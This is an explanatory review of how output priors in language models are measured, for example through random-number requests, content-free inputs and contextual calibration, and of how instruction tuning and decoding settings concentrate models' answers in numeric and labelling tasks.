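# Output biases and prior distributions in large language models: how they are measured and how they affect numeric and judgement tasks

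## What an output prior is and why it is hard to isolate

A large language model writes text by computing, at each step, a probability for every piece of text that could come next. When a question has a limited set of answers, such as yes or no, a number in a range, or a score out of ten, these probabilities give a distribution over the answers. That distribution depends on the particular case, such as the essay being scored or the objects being counted, but models also give some answers higher probability regardless of the case. The output prior is the probability a model gives each possible answer before it has any evidence from the case.

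A request for a random number isolates the prior almost completely, because it contains no case to judge. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open-weight models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and computed the probability of each reply. One of Google's small models, gemma-3-4b-it, gave 17 a probability of 0.9996 when its reply began with "Answer: ", compared with 0.033 if every number were equally likely. Researchers call such an imbalance a preference, meaning only that the probabilities are unequal.

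An earlier version of the same model, a base model trained only to predict text, gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly less than an even share. Developers train a base model further to follow requests and match human preferences. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chat.

### From scores to an answer

Models read and write tokens, the fragments of text in a fixed vocabulary: a common word, part of a rare word, a digit. For each token that could come next, the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With z(i) for the logit of token i and T for a setting called temperature, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives it as

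p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and higher ones spread it out.

At a given temperature, token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. At temperature T, a gap of g makes the higher-scoring token exp(g/T) times as likely as the other, so if the gap is large, that token stays much more likely at any ordinary temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draw answers from stated distributions and found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between the top two tokens. With a gap of 14, the top token is about 1.2 million times as likely as the second at temperature 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at temperature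 2, the highest the interface accepts. A 70/30 split between the two tokens would need a temperature near 17.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, which is called truncation. La Rosa (2026) describes the usual rules in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is less than a set fraction, such as 0.05, of the most probable token's. For top-p and min-p, it matters whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation, because temperature changes the probabilities both rules use. Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0.

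Numbers complicate this because one number may take several tokens. The token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show that Llama-3 encodes 100 as one token, while Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. In a digit-by-digit model, the probability of 17 is the probability of "1", times the probability of "7" after "1", times the probability of stopping there. Without the stopping factor, the probability of answering 1 would include every answer that starts with 1. Ansari also adds the probabilities of two spellings of each number, with and without a leading space, because most vocabularies treat them as different tokens.

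The spelling problem is worse for words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same limited probability even when they mean the same thing. An answer with many synonyms can therefore score low even when the model gives the underlying idea a high probability.

Temperature acts on each token separately, so changing it can change which number a model gives most often. Suppose a model starts its answer with "1" 60% of the time and with "2" 40% of the time. After "1" it writes "7" 55% of the time and "5" 45% of the time, and after "2" it always writes "3". The most probable complete answer is 23, at 40%, compared with 33% for 17. But at a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always writes "1" and then "7", so it nearly always answers 17.

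### The prior and the evidence

Bayes' rule offers a standard way to separate what a model would have answered anyway from what the case contributes. For an answer a and a case x, in logarithms, it reads

log P(a | x) = log P(a) + log P(x | a) − log P(x)

Here log P(a) is the prior term. The evidence term, log P(x | a), is the part of an answer's log-probability that depends on the particular case. The remaining term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) applies this rule to judging whether a statement is true, writing the log-odds of truth as the log-evidence plus the prior log-odds.

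For example, suppose one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a positive test result is ten times as likely in the sick as in the healthy. The prior log-odds are log(1/99), or −4.60, and a positive result adds log(10), or 2.30. The sum is −2.29 if the terms are added before they are rounded, which is a probability of about 9%.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, apply an equation of this form to language models. The log-ratio of two answers is the sum of a prior common to all prompts, an evidence term for the particular prompt, and noise. They say they do not assume that the network performs Bayesian inference, so the prior summarises the model's behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the network.

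Bayesian learning requires that a model's predictions not drift, on average, as its own samples accumulate in the prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that they did drift over longer runs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, report that general-purpose models released in several different years mostly violated Bayes' rule when they updated beliefs without reasoning steps, and did far better when they could reason and run code.

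Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial lean survives when a tool or a user suggests an answer. Bayes' rule gives the initial log-odds a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, which were drawn from a pool of Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models. With a weight of 0.4, an initial lead of 2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) counts for only 0.8. Their starting distribution also reflects how the model interpreted the problem, so it includes more than an output prior. Still, a plain sum of prior and evidence is probably only an approximation.

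### Why one answer cannot reveal the split

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8, which is a log-odds of 1.39. A prior of 1.39 with no evidence would produce that figure. So would a neutral prior with evidence of 1.39, or a prior of 2.20 with evidence of −0.81, which favours "no". Asking more questions does not by itself separate the prior from the evidence, because each question adds one observation and one unknown evidence term.

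To isolate the prior, researchers need to know independently what the evidence in a prompt supports. They therefore write probes, which are prompts where nothing favours one answer. Some probes ask for a random number. Others replace the real case with a content-free input, an empty or meaningless stand-in such as "N/A". Cheng and colleagues gave models random letters as if they were encrypted text and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. No shift fits random letters better than another, so any regular preference among shifts comes from the prior.

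A probe is still a prompt, and a different prompt can give a different prior. Holtzman and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that GPT-2 and GPT-3 assign to an answer with no context, but the estimates varied widely. So they used a short task-specific lead-in instead, such as the word "because".

In a more recent example, Ansari found that Qwen3-8B put a probability of 0.957 on 17 when choosing a number from 1 to 30 with the "Answer: " opening. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, let the same model write its own lead-in and found probabilities of 0.47 on 17 and 0.53 on 15. The two studies also differ in how they word the request and what they count as a finished answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lead-in. It does show that a description of Qwen3-8B's prior is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

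### When a prior is a mistake and when it is not

In the medical example the prior is correct information, and ignoring it would raise the estimated risk from 9% to 91%. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, and *CogBias* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kahneman and Tversky in 1973. It also cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 made the error about as often as people do.

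Removing a model's prior can also make it less accurate. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested four Qwen vision-language models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images. Zhang averaged each model's answer probabilities over many items to estimate its prior, then divided the prior out. But the answers the models favoured were also correct more often (the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.86), and the correction left each model with 2 to 15 fewer correct answers overall. On two other sets, where every image came with the same question and options, dividing out a prior estimated for that question raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points. That estimate needed at least eight cases with the same question, so it was unavailable for questions that occurred only once.

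A model's preference among equally good options has no basis in facts about the world. For example, 17 is no better a random number than 16. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 chose the label "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on a test set with equal numbers of each, so base rates don't justify that preference either.

Whether the uniform distribution is a fair reference depends on the request. It is fair when the prompt asks for a random draw from a stated range, when the options are interchangeable by design, or when the input is content-free and the real cases divide evenly among the labels. It is a poor reference for questions whose true answers are unevenly distributed, like those in A-OKVQA. The request "give me a number between 1 and 30" is a borderline case. Every number in the range is valid, but as Huang and Liu observe, equal validity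 does not require equal probability. A model that always replies 17 has done what the user asked, though it would fail if the user had asked for a random number.

### Measuring the distance from a reference

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, if four options have probabilities [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1], a uniform distribution would give each 0.25, so the absolute differences are 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. These add up to 0.90, so the distance is 0.45, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. The distance between identical distributions is 0. The greatest possible distance from uniform over N options is 1 − 1/N, here 0.75, so raw distances over ranges of different sizes are not quite comparable.

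Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H = −Σ p log p. The example has an entropy of 0.94 nats, against a maximum of log 4, or 1.39. Entropy does not depend on which option is most likely, so moving the 0.7 to the second option leaves it unchanged, although the two distributions are 0.6 apart in total variation.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), compares a distribution p with another, q. When q is uniform, it equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of p, which is 0.446 nats in the example (the closeness to 0.45 is a coincidence). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.430, but the difference can be much larger. If a model gives zero probability to an option that the reference allows, KL(reference‖model) is infinite, while KL(model‖reference) may be finite. Filbry and colleagues put the correct distribution first to penalise a model heavily for ruling out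 a hypothesis that is still possible.

By these measures, instruction tuning usually makes random choices less even. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models with at most eight billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance from uniform grew in every pair, by 0.115 in SmolLM2-1.7B and by 0.831 in gemma-3-4b. Jang and colleagues measured how far answers from OLMo-2, an open model family, fell from five stated distributions at successive stages of training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

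*RBCorr* (2026) found that tuned models spread their answers over the labels more evenly than base versions on yes/no and multiple-choice test sets, in model families that include Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. This does not show that tuning flattens the prior, because the questions contained evidence about the answers, and a model that gets more of a balanced test set right will use the labels more evenly for that reason alone.

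### The model, the decoder and the histogram

The distribution a user observes differs from the one the model computed, because the decoder, the software that draws each token, first applies temperature and truncation. At temperature 0.5, the example above becomes roughly [0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02], and its distance from uniform grows from 0.45 to 0.69. Min-p with a fraction of 0.2, applied to the original example, would discard every option below 0.14 and leave only the most probable one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would make the base version of OLMo-2-7B repeat one number forever, even though the model's distribution over 1 to 30 is only 0.063 from uniform.

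The decoder usually contributes little to a repeated answer, although in principle it could be the entire cause. Ansari found that top-p truncation at 0.95 and temperature 1.0 added a median of 0.035 to the distance from uniform, and never more than 0.082. The effect can be larger at lower temperatures. With Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, the same truncation cut the possible answers from 30 to 5 on one computer and to 11 on another. The two results differed because tiny rounding differences decided which numbers fell below the cut.

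Most studies use only a histogram of answers from repeated calls, which adds sampling error. Jang and colleagues made 200 calls for each condition. A perfectly uniform source sampled 200 times over the numbers 1 to 100 would, on average, appear to be about 0.27 from uniform in total variation distance, because some numbers come up more often by chance. Their main result, that GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls, is far too large to be sampling error, but a modest preference for one number over its neighbour would be hard to distinguish from it. Ansari avoids the problem by computing the probabilities directly, which requires access to the full set of logits. Closed models provide at most a few of their top probabilities (Jang and colleagues could read twenty per token from GPT-4o), so researchers often have only a histogram for the rest of the distribution.

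## Asking for a random number

Ansari computes the probability of every integer in a range directly, while most other researchers have counted replies. Both methods show that instruction-tuned models favour a few numbers. The numbers they favour depend on the model, the range, the language and the wording of the request.

### Computing the probability of every reply

Ansari's request is "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", followed by an instruction to reply with only the number. To find the probability of the reply 17, the program appends one spelling of 17 to the prompt, runs the model once, and records the probability of each token in that spelling given the text before it. It multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies by the probability that the model stops there. It does the same for the spelling with a leading space and adds the two results:

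P(n) = Σ_v [ Π_i P(v_i | prompt, v_1 … v_(i−1)) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v runs over the two spellings of n, and i over the tokens in each spelling.

The stop factor separates the reply 1 from longer replies that begin with 1. Suppose a model that writes numbers one digit at a time starts its reply with "1" 60% of the time. After "1" it stops 5% of the time and writes "7" 70% of the time, and after "17" it always stops. The reply 1 has probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and 17 has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Without the stop factor, the reply 1 would appear to have probability 0.60, which includes the 0.42 for 17.

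Ansari counts a reply as finished when the model produces an end-of-text token, an end-of-turn marker or a line break. A chat model might continue after a line break, so this rule can overstate how often the model replies with only a number. Ansari did not repeat the calculation without counting line breaks as endings.

The sum of P(n) from 1 to N is the valid mass, the probability that the whole reply is one integer in the range. Dividing each P(n) by the valid mass gives the distribution that Ansari compares with uniform. When the valid mass is low, this distribution describes only a small part of the model's behaviour. For example, only 2.7% of replies from the base version of Mistral-7B would be bare integers, although it seems to be the most even model in the study, at 0.061 from uniform over 1 to 30. Ansari leaves out any case with a valid mass below 10%.

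Chat models often begin with something other than a number. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, starts with "Sure" 41% of the time. Ansari therefore also ran each tuned model with "Answer: " already written at the start of its reply, which is called prefilling. Base models have no chat turns, so Ansari gave them two worked examples and then "A:", which a number naturally follows. Prefilling makes the tuned models answer at a fixed position too. Otherwise, a difference between base and tuned versions might come from the position rather than from training. The prompts still differ, though, because only the base models saw examples.

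Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning first, and the probability that they start with a number is close to zero. Ansari switched the reasoning off, so the results may not hold for these models in their default setting.

### Base and tuned models compared

The study tested 18 open-weight model lines of up to eight billion parameters on ranges ending at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. In 15 lines, both the base and tuned versions gave enough valid replies to compare. These are the 15 pairs described earlier, and in all of them the answers became less even after tuning. The change was largest in gemma-3-4b, whose distance from an even distribution over 1 to 30 rose from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a possible 0.967. If the pairs were independent and equally likely to move in either direction, all 15 would move the same way about once in 16,000 trials. However, several pairs come from the same developer,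 so they are not fully independent.

For each range, the table gives the number that most often ranked first. It covers 16 base models and 33 tuned cases. Most tuned models count as two cases because Ansari measured them both with and without prefilling. The last two columns show the median distance from a uniform distribution as a fraction of the largest distance possible for that range.

| Range | Commonest favourite, base | Commonest favourite, tuned | Relative distance, base | Relative distance, tuned |
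|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 1–10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 1–20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1–30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 1–100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) | 0.24 | 0.85 |

In the two smallest ranges, most tuned models favour the same number, and most base models also favour it, but less strongly. In ranges that go above 10, no number is the favourite in more than 42% of tuned cases, and the base model's favourite does not predict the tuned model's. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B gives 17 a probability of 0.178, more than any other number up to 30. After tuning, the probability of 17 is 0.0004 and that of 15 is 0.993. Across the 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten and fell in five.

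Models underweight some kinds of number more consistently. Base models gave the endpoints, 1 and N, between 0.30 and 0.60 times the average probability of the numbers between them. In tuned models the median ratio was below 0.001 in every range. Base models gave multiples of 10, excluding the endpoints, about the share they would have under a uniform distribution: 0.99 times that share for numbers up to 20, 1.12 up to 30 and 0.92 up to 100. The tuned medians for the same ranges were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.00. Other multiples of 5 fell less sharply in tuned models, to between 0.16 and 0.59 of a uniform share.

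Concentration alone partly explains why round numbers get so little probability. The median tuned distribution over 1 to 30 is about as far from uniform as an even split among eight of the thirty numbers, so most numbers get very little, whether round or not. With the endpoints removed, the only multiples of 10 in that range are 10 and 20, and both could get little probability by chance. The result for 1 to 100 is harder to explain by chance. The median distance there corresponds to an even split among about 16 numbers. If those 16 were chosen at random, all nine round numbers would be left out roughly 19% of the time, but they received almost nothing in at least half the tuned cases.

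A single favourite number can make a model appear to prefer odd or even numbers, so Ansari corrected for this. In an early version of the comparison, odd numbers from 1 to 5 were ahead by a factor of 7.32, only because nearly every tuned model favours 3. The corrected version leaves out the favourite, the endpoints and the multiples of 5. For numbers up to 100, tuned models give an odd number about twice the probability of an even one at the median, and 27 of 33 cases lean towards odd numbers. Up to 20 and up to 30, 12 of the 33 lean towards even numbers. Tuned models also seem to favour primes, but this could equally be a bias against multiples of 3, because the only non-primes left in the comparison up to 30 are 9, 21 and 27.

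Truncation added little to the distance from uniform. It also barely raised the probability of the favourite numbers, multiplying it by a median of 1.04 at temperature 1.0.

### Checks and limits

Ansari tested the calculation against 5,000 replies sampled from Qwen3-0.6B at temperature 0.7, without prefilling, for numbers up to 30. The predicted share of bare integers was 15.0%, and the sampled share was 14.4%. Among valid replies, the most common number, 15, had a predicted probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587. The distance from uniform was 0.708 by calculation and 0.728 by sampling, and sampling noise tends to inflate that distance. The match is good, but the comparison uses only about 720 valid replies from one small model.

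The method also skips unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, such as "1" followed by "7" when the vocabulary has a single token for "17". Each P(n) is therefore a lower bound, and the amount of missing probability is unknown. All the prompts were in English, and Ansari used a single main wording.

The worked examples given to base models are probably a more serious problem for the comparison. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked models for uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, with 0 to 10 examples in the prompt. They tested four LLaMA base models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. More examples usually brought the distribution closer to uniform. The two largest models came close to uniform, but only with at least one example. The two examples may therefore explain some of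 the evenness that Ansari found in base models.

They are unlikely to account for all of it. Given the same prompts, Alpaca-7B's distribution was further from uniform than LLaMA-7B's, although Alpaca-7B more often produced a number in the right format. Renda and colleagues got these results by scoring every candidate number from the logits, so Ansari is wrong to describe all earlier studies as based on sampling. The candidate numbers all had two decimal places, so none was the beginning of another and the prefix problem did not arise.

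### Studies that count replies

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for an integer from 0 to 10 without giving any examples, and collected 1,500 valid replies from each model. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions, each with 8 and with 70 billion parameters. On a chi-squared measure, the replies from every tuned version were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as those from its base model. Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin.

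These results extend Ansari's finding to much larger models. The 70-billion-parameter versions, including the base models, were further from uniform than the 8-billion ones. The other three tuned versions used Tulu, an open set of tuning methods. The one trained only on example replies stayed closest to uniform, which fits the stage-by-stage measurements from OLMo-2.

This kind of concentration can occur without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its replies. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an influential early post, originally named that method as the cause in its title. Its author later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, the model discussed, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was never trained this way.

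When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply, the overall frequencies became much more even. Three of the four tuned versions with 70 billion parameters were closer to uniform than the base model. But the tuned models usually gave ten different numbers. A true random source choosing from 0 to 10 would do that about once in 650 sequences, and would most often produce three repeats, as the base models did. A model that avoids repeating numbers will use the range evenly even if its first choice is always the same, so a long list is weak evidence of the prior for a single answer.

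The same models also played games in which predictable players lose more often. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and an opponent searched the place to which the model gave the highest probability. Perfectly random play would have earned a net score of 71 (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses). The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51, and Meta's tuned version scored −38. In rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent, they scored −15 and −50, where random play would score 0. The tuned version that chose numbers most evenly had the second-best score, behind the base model, in three of the four combinations of game and model size. The random-number probe therefore gave some indication of how these models would make other arbitrary choices. The evidence is limited because it covers only five versions of one model at each size, and hiding places, like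 random numbers, have no correct answer.

#### Language and temperature

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, tested how much models' favourite numbers depend on the language of the request. The study used 100 calls for each combination of six models, seven languages, three number ranges and six temperatures, 75,600 in total. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0, were closed, and the other four were open-weight: Phi-4, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 14B.

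The favourites resemble Ansari's, usually 3 for numbers up to 5 and 7 for numbers up to 10. For numbers up to 100, the study lists 37, 47 and 73 as the most popular, and mentions 42 as a well-known exception to the preference for primes. In Ansari's data, 42 leads and 73 comes second. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 gave any answers below 20 or above 90, and they rarely did. With 100 calls and 100 possible answers, the exact order of the favourites is uncertain, but chance does not explain why answers below 20 or above 90 are so rare.

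Changing the language sometimes changed the answer. At temperature 2.0, Gemini 2.0 picked 7 from the range 1 to 10 in every English call, 92% of Hindi calls, 54% of Spanish calls and 34% of Japanese calls. When the range was 1 to 5, it picked 1 most often in Japanese, even though models otherwise almost never chose an endpoint. DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 over 7 in Chinese. A measured prior for numbers therefore depends on the language as well as the model.

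Raising the temperature made Gemini 2.0's answers more varied in some languages, but had little effect on Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 2.0, between 10% and 15% of GPT-4o-mini's replies contained nonsense after the number.

Reasoning before answering made little difference either. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length, proposing to roll dice, run Python code it could not run, or take digits from π. It sometimes considered as many as 40 numbers before answering, and its final answer often differed from the one its reasoning had settled on. It scored slightly higher than most other models on the study's index of randomness, but its answers were still far from uniform. This is only one model, so Ansari might have found something different with Qwen3's reasoning switched on.

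More recent informal tests show the same pattern in a smaller range. In *Picking a Random Number*, Mihalik asked models from the major AI companies for a number from 1 to 6. Every company had at least one model that always answered 4, and 4 was the most common answer among the rest.

### How people choose numbers

People choose numbers unevenly too. Kubovy and Psotka (1976), in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this survey and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, compared with the 10% that an even split would give.

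A fondness for 7 itself would not explain all of Kubovy and Psotka's results. Only 17% chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, according to *Catch-up service*, a newsletter that retells the study. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous. In their account, the endpoints are too obvious, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and the other even numbers and multiples of 3 belong to familiar series, which leaves 7.

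Ansari checked each part of it against the models:

- Tuned models almost never give the endpoints, and base models give them less often than other numbers.
- Most tuned models lean towards odd numbers, but the majority is large only in the range 1 to 100.
- Models do not generally avoid the midpoint. In the range 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3, which is the usual favourite. Only tuned models in the range 1 to 100 rank a number near the middle slightly below average.
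- The evidence on multiples of 3 is inconclusive, because a bias against them looks the same as a preference for primes.

Like language models, people may avoid round numbers. Coronado-Blázquez mentions an informal survey of 200,000 people by a YouTube channel, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The most popular included 7, 37, 73 and 77. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation does not cover avoidance of round numbers, and Ansari cites no human equivalent of the models' behaviour.

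The favourite numbers of people and tuned models match less well. Both favour 7 in the range 1 to 10. For 1 to 20, an informal collection of people's answers in Discover's *The Power of...7 ?* had 7 and 17 tied as the favourites. In Ansari's data for that range, the most frequent answer was 14 in twelve of the 33 tuned cases, 13 in eight, and 7 and 17 in only two each.

The models are also much more predictable than a crowd of people. In a YouGov survey, 33% of Britons chose 7 from the range 1 to 10. In Coronado-Blázquez's tests, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it about 80% of the time. A model could have learned from human writing that 7 is a common "random" choice and still choose it more often than people do.

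Coronado-Blázquez attributes the models' choices to human habits in the training text. The base models Ansari tested also learned from such text, yet they choose round numbers about as often as uniform sampling would, and their choices are spread far more evenly overall than those of tuned models. The pretraining text is therefore at most part of the explanation. The tuning data may contain more of these habits, but Ansari did not test this.

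### Choosing between two numbers

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues asked newer models to choose between two numbers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and the open-weight Qwen 3.5 35B.

The experiment used 200 numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999, each placed in two pairs. Each model chose between the numbers in every pair, in both orders and with each of 50 wordings of the question "which do you prefer?", for a total of 20,000 choices per model.

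Each model chose the larger of the two numbers between 70% and 79% of the time. When only one number was prime, the models chose it 60% to 73% of the time, though the preference was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5. The order of the numbers affected some models' choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first number shown 63% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash chose it half the time.

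Results for round numbers conflict. When choosing between a multiple of 10 and another number, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini chose the multiple of 10 only 37% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 52% of the time. But multiples of 10 are never prime, and their final zero tends to lower the sum of their digits. Both properties make the models less likely to choose a number. Blumer and colleagues therefore built pairs that differed in one property and were as similar as possible in the others. In these pairs, being a multiple of 10 raised a number's chance of being chosen by 31 to 35 percentage points above 50%. Ansari found the opposite with open requests, although the models were different as well as the question.

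A forced choice might show different preferences from an open request, partly because an open request mainly reveals the favourites. Suppose a model gives 17 a probability of 0.9996, 20 a probability of 0.0003 and 16 a probability of 0.0001. Someone who collected a few hundred replies would probably see only 17. If the model kept the same proportions when offered only 16 and 20, it would choose 20 three times out of four.

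The proportions may change, however, because the pair is part of the prompt, and the model can respond to which number is larger and which comes first. In an open request for a number from 1 to N, tuned models almost never give N, but they usually choose the larger number in a pair.

Asking for a preferred number is also different from asking for a random one, because a preferred number doesn't have to look random. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number between 1 and 100 and another group for their favourite.

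Even among questions about preference, the wording changed the results. When asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the smaller number, reversing its usual preference. That wording also produced the most consistent answers. In an earlier set of comparisons covering every possible pair, only 0.2% of its choices under that wording conflicted with a single ranking of all the numbers, compared with a third when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy". Wording also affected some models more than others. It accounted for 19.5% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices but only 3.6% in Gemini 3 Flash's.

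## Empty and reordered questions: measuring preferences among answer labels

Researchers measure a language model's preferences among answer labels in two ways. Some replace the case that the model must judge, such as a film review to be labelled positive or negative, with a content-free input. Others keep the case but change the order of the options, the symbols that stand for them or the wording of the question, and record which answers change.

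### Dividing by the answer to an empty question

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, a method of the first kind. They used few-shot prompts, which show a model several solved examples, or demonstrations, before the case it must judge. One prompt contained a negative film review and a positive one, both labelled. When they replaced the review to be judged with "N/A", GPT-3 gave the label "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" supports neither label.

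Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability of that label for the empty input, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

q(a) = [P(a | x) / P(a | empty)] / Σ_b [P(b | x) / P(b | empty)]

Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a real case, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the empty input. Dividing each real-case probability by its empty-input probability gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5. Dividing these by their sum, 2.7, gives corrected probabilities of about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. The first label still wins, but its lead over the second falls from 0.30 to 0.07. With the GPT-3 prompt, the correction can change the answer, because it lowers a review's Positive score from 60% to 48%.

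In logarithms, the division subtracts the prior term of Bayes' rule and leaves the evidence term plus a constant. The corrected figures are therefore proper probabilities only if the labels are equally common among the real cases. Otherwise, the user needs to multiply the figures by the true base rates and rescale them again. "Calibration" here means correcting for a measured preference, not matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

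Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. A label's position could outweigh its frequency. When three of the four demonstrations were positive but the last was negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Reordering four demonstrations could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

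All three effects tend to shift the probabilities for every case in the same direction, so a single correction can work. For one prompt, a cutoff of 0.68 for "Positive", instead of 0.50, would have given 94% accuracy. Calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. But two of the three effects come from the prompt, so the empty input measures a preference produced by the model and its demonstrations together.

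Multiplying token probabilities penalises labels with several tokens, and the usual remedy, taking the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, can favour them too much. For example, if a three-token label has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.08 and the cube root is 0.43. A one-token label with a probability of 0.2 would score higher than the three-token label under the first method and lower under the second. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "Business & Finance", whose last word is almost certain once the model has written "Business &".

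Contextual calibration without the root does worse than raw probabilities, because a long label has a tiny probability for the empty input and dividing by it inflates the label's score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification sets, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. The average was 54.2 with raw probabilities and 15.4 with contextual calibration of whole labels. Taking the root before dividing gave an average of 63.5, although it did worse than raw probabilities on the two sets with the fewest labels.

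### When an empty input carries information

The method assumes that "N/A" favours no label, which is not always true. Some tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another or answers a question. Replacing both texts with "N/A" makes them identical, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that this pushed the model's prediction towards "entailment", the label for sentences that do follow. Dividing by the probabilities from this empty input then penalises entailment in real cases, where the two texts differ.

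Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that using the single placeholder "N/A" to correct the label preferences of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, made it lean towards the positive label in sentiment tasks. Replacing "N/A" with a random English word worked better overall, and random text as long as a typical input worked better still.

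Fei and colleagues also found label preferences that do not appear when a model is tested on random English words. They asked GPT-J whether random words were hateful or neutral. The model favoured neither label when the words were general English, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they came from the tweets in the test set. Fei and colleagues measured this shift as the total variation distance between the two sets of label probabilities, which is about 0.45 here.

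Their method, domain-context calibration, uses random words from the task's own texts. It averages the label probabilities over M random texts, each as long as an average case, and divides by that average:

P̄(a) = (1/M) Σ_m P(a | random text m)

answer = the label with the largest P(a | x) / P̄(a)

With M = 20 and eight demonstrations, this raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 on three tweet datasets from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. It also raised GPT-3's score from 47.4 to 61.8 and that of the later text-davinci-002 from 58.5 to 71.9.

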